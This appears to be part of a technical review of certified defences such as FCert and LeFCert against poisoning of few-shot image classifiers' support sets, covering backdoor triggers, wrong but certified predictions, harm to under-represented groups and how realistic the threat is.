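In the example with five samples of class A at (1, 0) and five of class B at (0, 1), the test input at (0.8, 0.6) belongs to A. An attacker who alters the image enough to move its embedding to (0.6, 0.8) gets the label B without poisoning any of the samples. The certified size is 2 both before and after the change, so the user can't use it to detect the attack.

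The guarantee partly covers attacks that combine poisoned support samples with a trigger in the test image. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to two of class B's five samples, hoping that any test image with the same sticker will be labelled B. A certificate computed for the test image with the sticker guarantees that the two altered samples cannot change its label. The attack can then succeed only if the sticker itself moves the test embedding towards B's clean samples. A small sticker may not do that with a trustworthy encoder, but a backdoored encoder is designed so that it does.

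Wang and colleagues suggest combining FCert with a certified defence against altered test inputs. If smoothing limits the shift of the test embedding to ρ, each trimmed mean of straight-line distances also shifts by at most ρ, as it does for altered support images in LeFCert-L. With a per-class budget, the label is then safe against both attacks if

$$U_y(T)+\rho < L_c(T)-\rho \quad \text{for every rival } c.$$

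The gap between the two bounds must exceed 2ρ instead of zero. With that method's settings, ρ is about 0.08, so the gap must exceed about 0.16.

Those settings allow for a change of length 0.1 in the pixels, which is far too small to cover a visible trigger. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, the size Huang and colleagues used, contains 768 colour values, and changing each by half the pixel range gives a change of length about 14. For now, a user who expects visible triggers needs a separate defence, or control over how the test images are taken.

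### Stable predictions that are wrong

A cat-or-dog classifier will label a picture of a fox as either a cat or a dog. If most of the dog samples are much closer to the fox than the cat samples are, the label "dog" will have a high certified size. An unusual cat can also be labelled "dog" with a high certified size for the same reason.

To judge a single prediction, users need to know how often certified predictions are correct. Certified accuracy does not measure this, because it does not count the wrong predictions that also get a certificate. The results from Lai and colleagues do give a lower limit on that rate, which is reached if every wrong prediction is certified.

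| Method and task | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | Certified predictions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeFCert, CIFAR-FS, T = 3 | 98% | 96% | at least 98% |
| FCert, CIFAR-FS, T = 3 | 88% | 72% | at least 86% |
| FCert, CiteSeer, T = 1 | 53% | 47% | at least 50% |

The true shares are probably higher, because many wrong predictions have margins too narrow to earn a certificate. But on CiteSeer, the published figures are consistent with no more than half of the certified labels being correct. A user can check this by counting how many wrong predictions are certified on held-out inputs with trusted labels.

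### Unusual but legitimate members of a class

Suppose a skin disease is represented by three photographs on light skin and two on dark skin, and a harmless rash by five photographs. A new photograph shows the disease on dark skin. It has these distances:

- Disease: 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70
- Rash: 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60

| Rule | Score of the disease | Score of the rash | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
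| Average distance | 0.46 | 0.52 | disease |
| Trimmed mean, m = 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | disease |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.50 | rash |

The two samples in the support set nearest to this patient both show the disease, but the median discards them, so the default version of FCert misclassifies the patient even with no attacker present.

The wrong label gets no certificate here, because replacing one disease sample could move that class's median from 0.60 to 0.20. The certified size is therefore zero, which gives the user a reason to look again. That warning disappears if only one disease photograph shows dark skin. The distances might then be 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, and one replacement in each class could lower the disease score only to 0.60 and raise the rash score only to 0.55, so FCert certifies the wrong label at T = 1. The certificate guarantees that no single sample can change the label,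 and that includes a genuine photograph of an under-represented patient.

The published tests of FCert and LeFCert report averages over all test inputs, which would hide such errors. Better evidence comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and a server often combines their updates with a median or a trimmed mean. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) notes that such rules assume the devices hold similar data, which is often false. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research in which robust rules filtered out honest participants with rare data, especially from minority groups. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) advocates robust aggregation but also acknowledges that the filtering may discard minority perspectives.

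*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras, 2025) measures the conflict. Poisoning defences removed samples from minority groups along with the poison, and in one case this lowered the model's robustness for those groups from 55% to 41%. Methods that protect minorities by giving unusual samples more weight also gave more weight to poison, which raised one attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. These experiments involved training whole models, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a prototype classifier, but the cause is the same because the defence treats unusualness as evidence of tampering in both settings.

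The best available response is to use extra information about groups. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) looks for outliers within each subgroup of each class, so that a dark-skin photograph is compared only with other dark-skin photographs. In the example, the two dark-skin disease samples would form their own subclass with a score of 0.175, and the patient would get the right label. But a subclass of two has no protection against poisoning, so the user would need at least three samples in each subclass.

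*FUSE* (2026) instead uses a small trusted set of labelled data to distinguish honest but unusual participants in federated learning from malicious ones. That suits a server that combines updates from many devices, but a few-shot user with five trusted images of each class could simply use those as the support set.

### How realistic the threat is

The main concern of the reviewers who accepted FCert for the IEEE symposium was that poisoning of few-shot support sets may not be common or realistic in many settings. Wang and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that an attacker may be unable to poison a support set that is small and comes from a trusted source. Neither they nor Lai and colleagues point to a case in which someone poisoned a deployed few-shot classifier.

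A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 images, which a person can check in a few minutes. Wang et al. and Lai et al. reply that inspection misses subtly altered images, such as feature collisions. It would also miss genuine but atypical photographs. It would catch the crudest attacks the certificates allow for, such as copies of the test image under the wrong label. A user who can take 25 new photographs avoids all these attacks without any certificate.

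Someone who wants a particular input misclassified also has to know that input in advance. The people most likely to know it are those who will submit it, and they can usually alter it directly. That is easier than getting images into a stranger's support set, and the certificate does not cover altered inputs. Poisoning makes most sense for an attacker who can reach the support set but not the test input, such as a seller who wants a competitor's product photographs put in the wrong category.

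How the user obtains the support samples matters most.

| Source of the support samples | Attacker's way in | Premises most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own photographs | almost none | trustworthy encoder, clean test input, representative majority |
| Images scraped from the web | a compromised site or an expired domain | poisoned minority |
| Crowdsourced labels | one person with many assignments or accounts | poisoned minority, fixed class sizes |
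| An automated pipeline with no human review | any source the pipeline reads | poisoned minority, fixed class sizes |

For a common class such as dogs, an attacker's image is unlikely to be among the few that a user scrapes. Rare classes, where few-shot classifiers are most useful, are more exposed because a single site may hold most of the available pictures. For crowdsourced data, Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who often supply training examples, but say the practical feasibility is less well studied.

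The case for a certificate is strongest in automated pipelines. A service that builds a new 25-image classifier for each of 1,000 customers relies on 25,000 support images. Nobody is likely to inspect them all, and certifying each prediction takes almost no computation. The service can also record the source of each image and fix the class sizes in its code, which enforces two of the premises that scraping and crowdsourcing put at risk.
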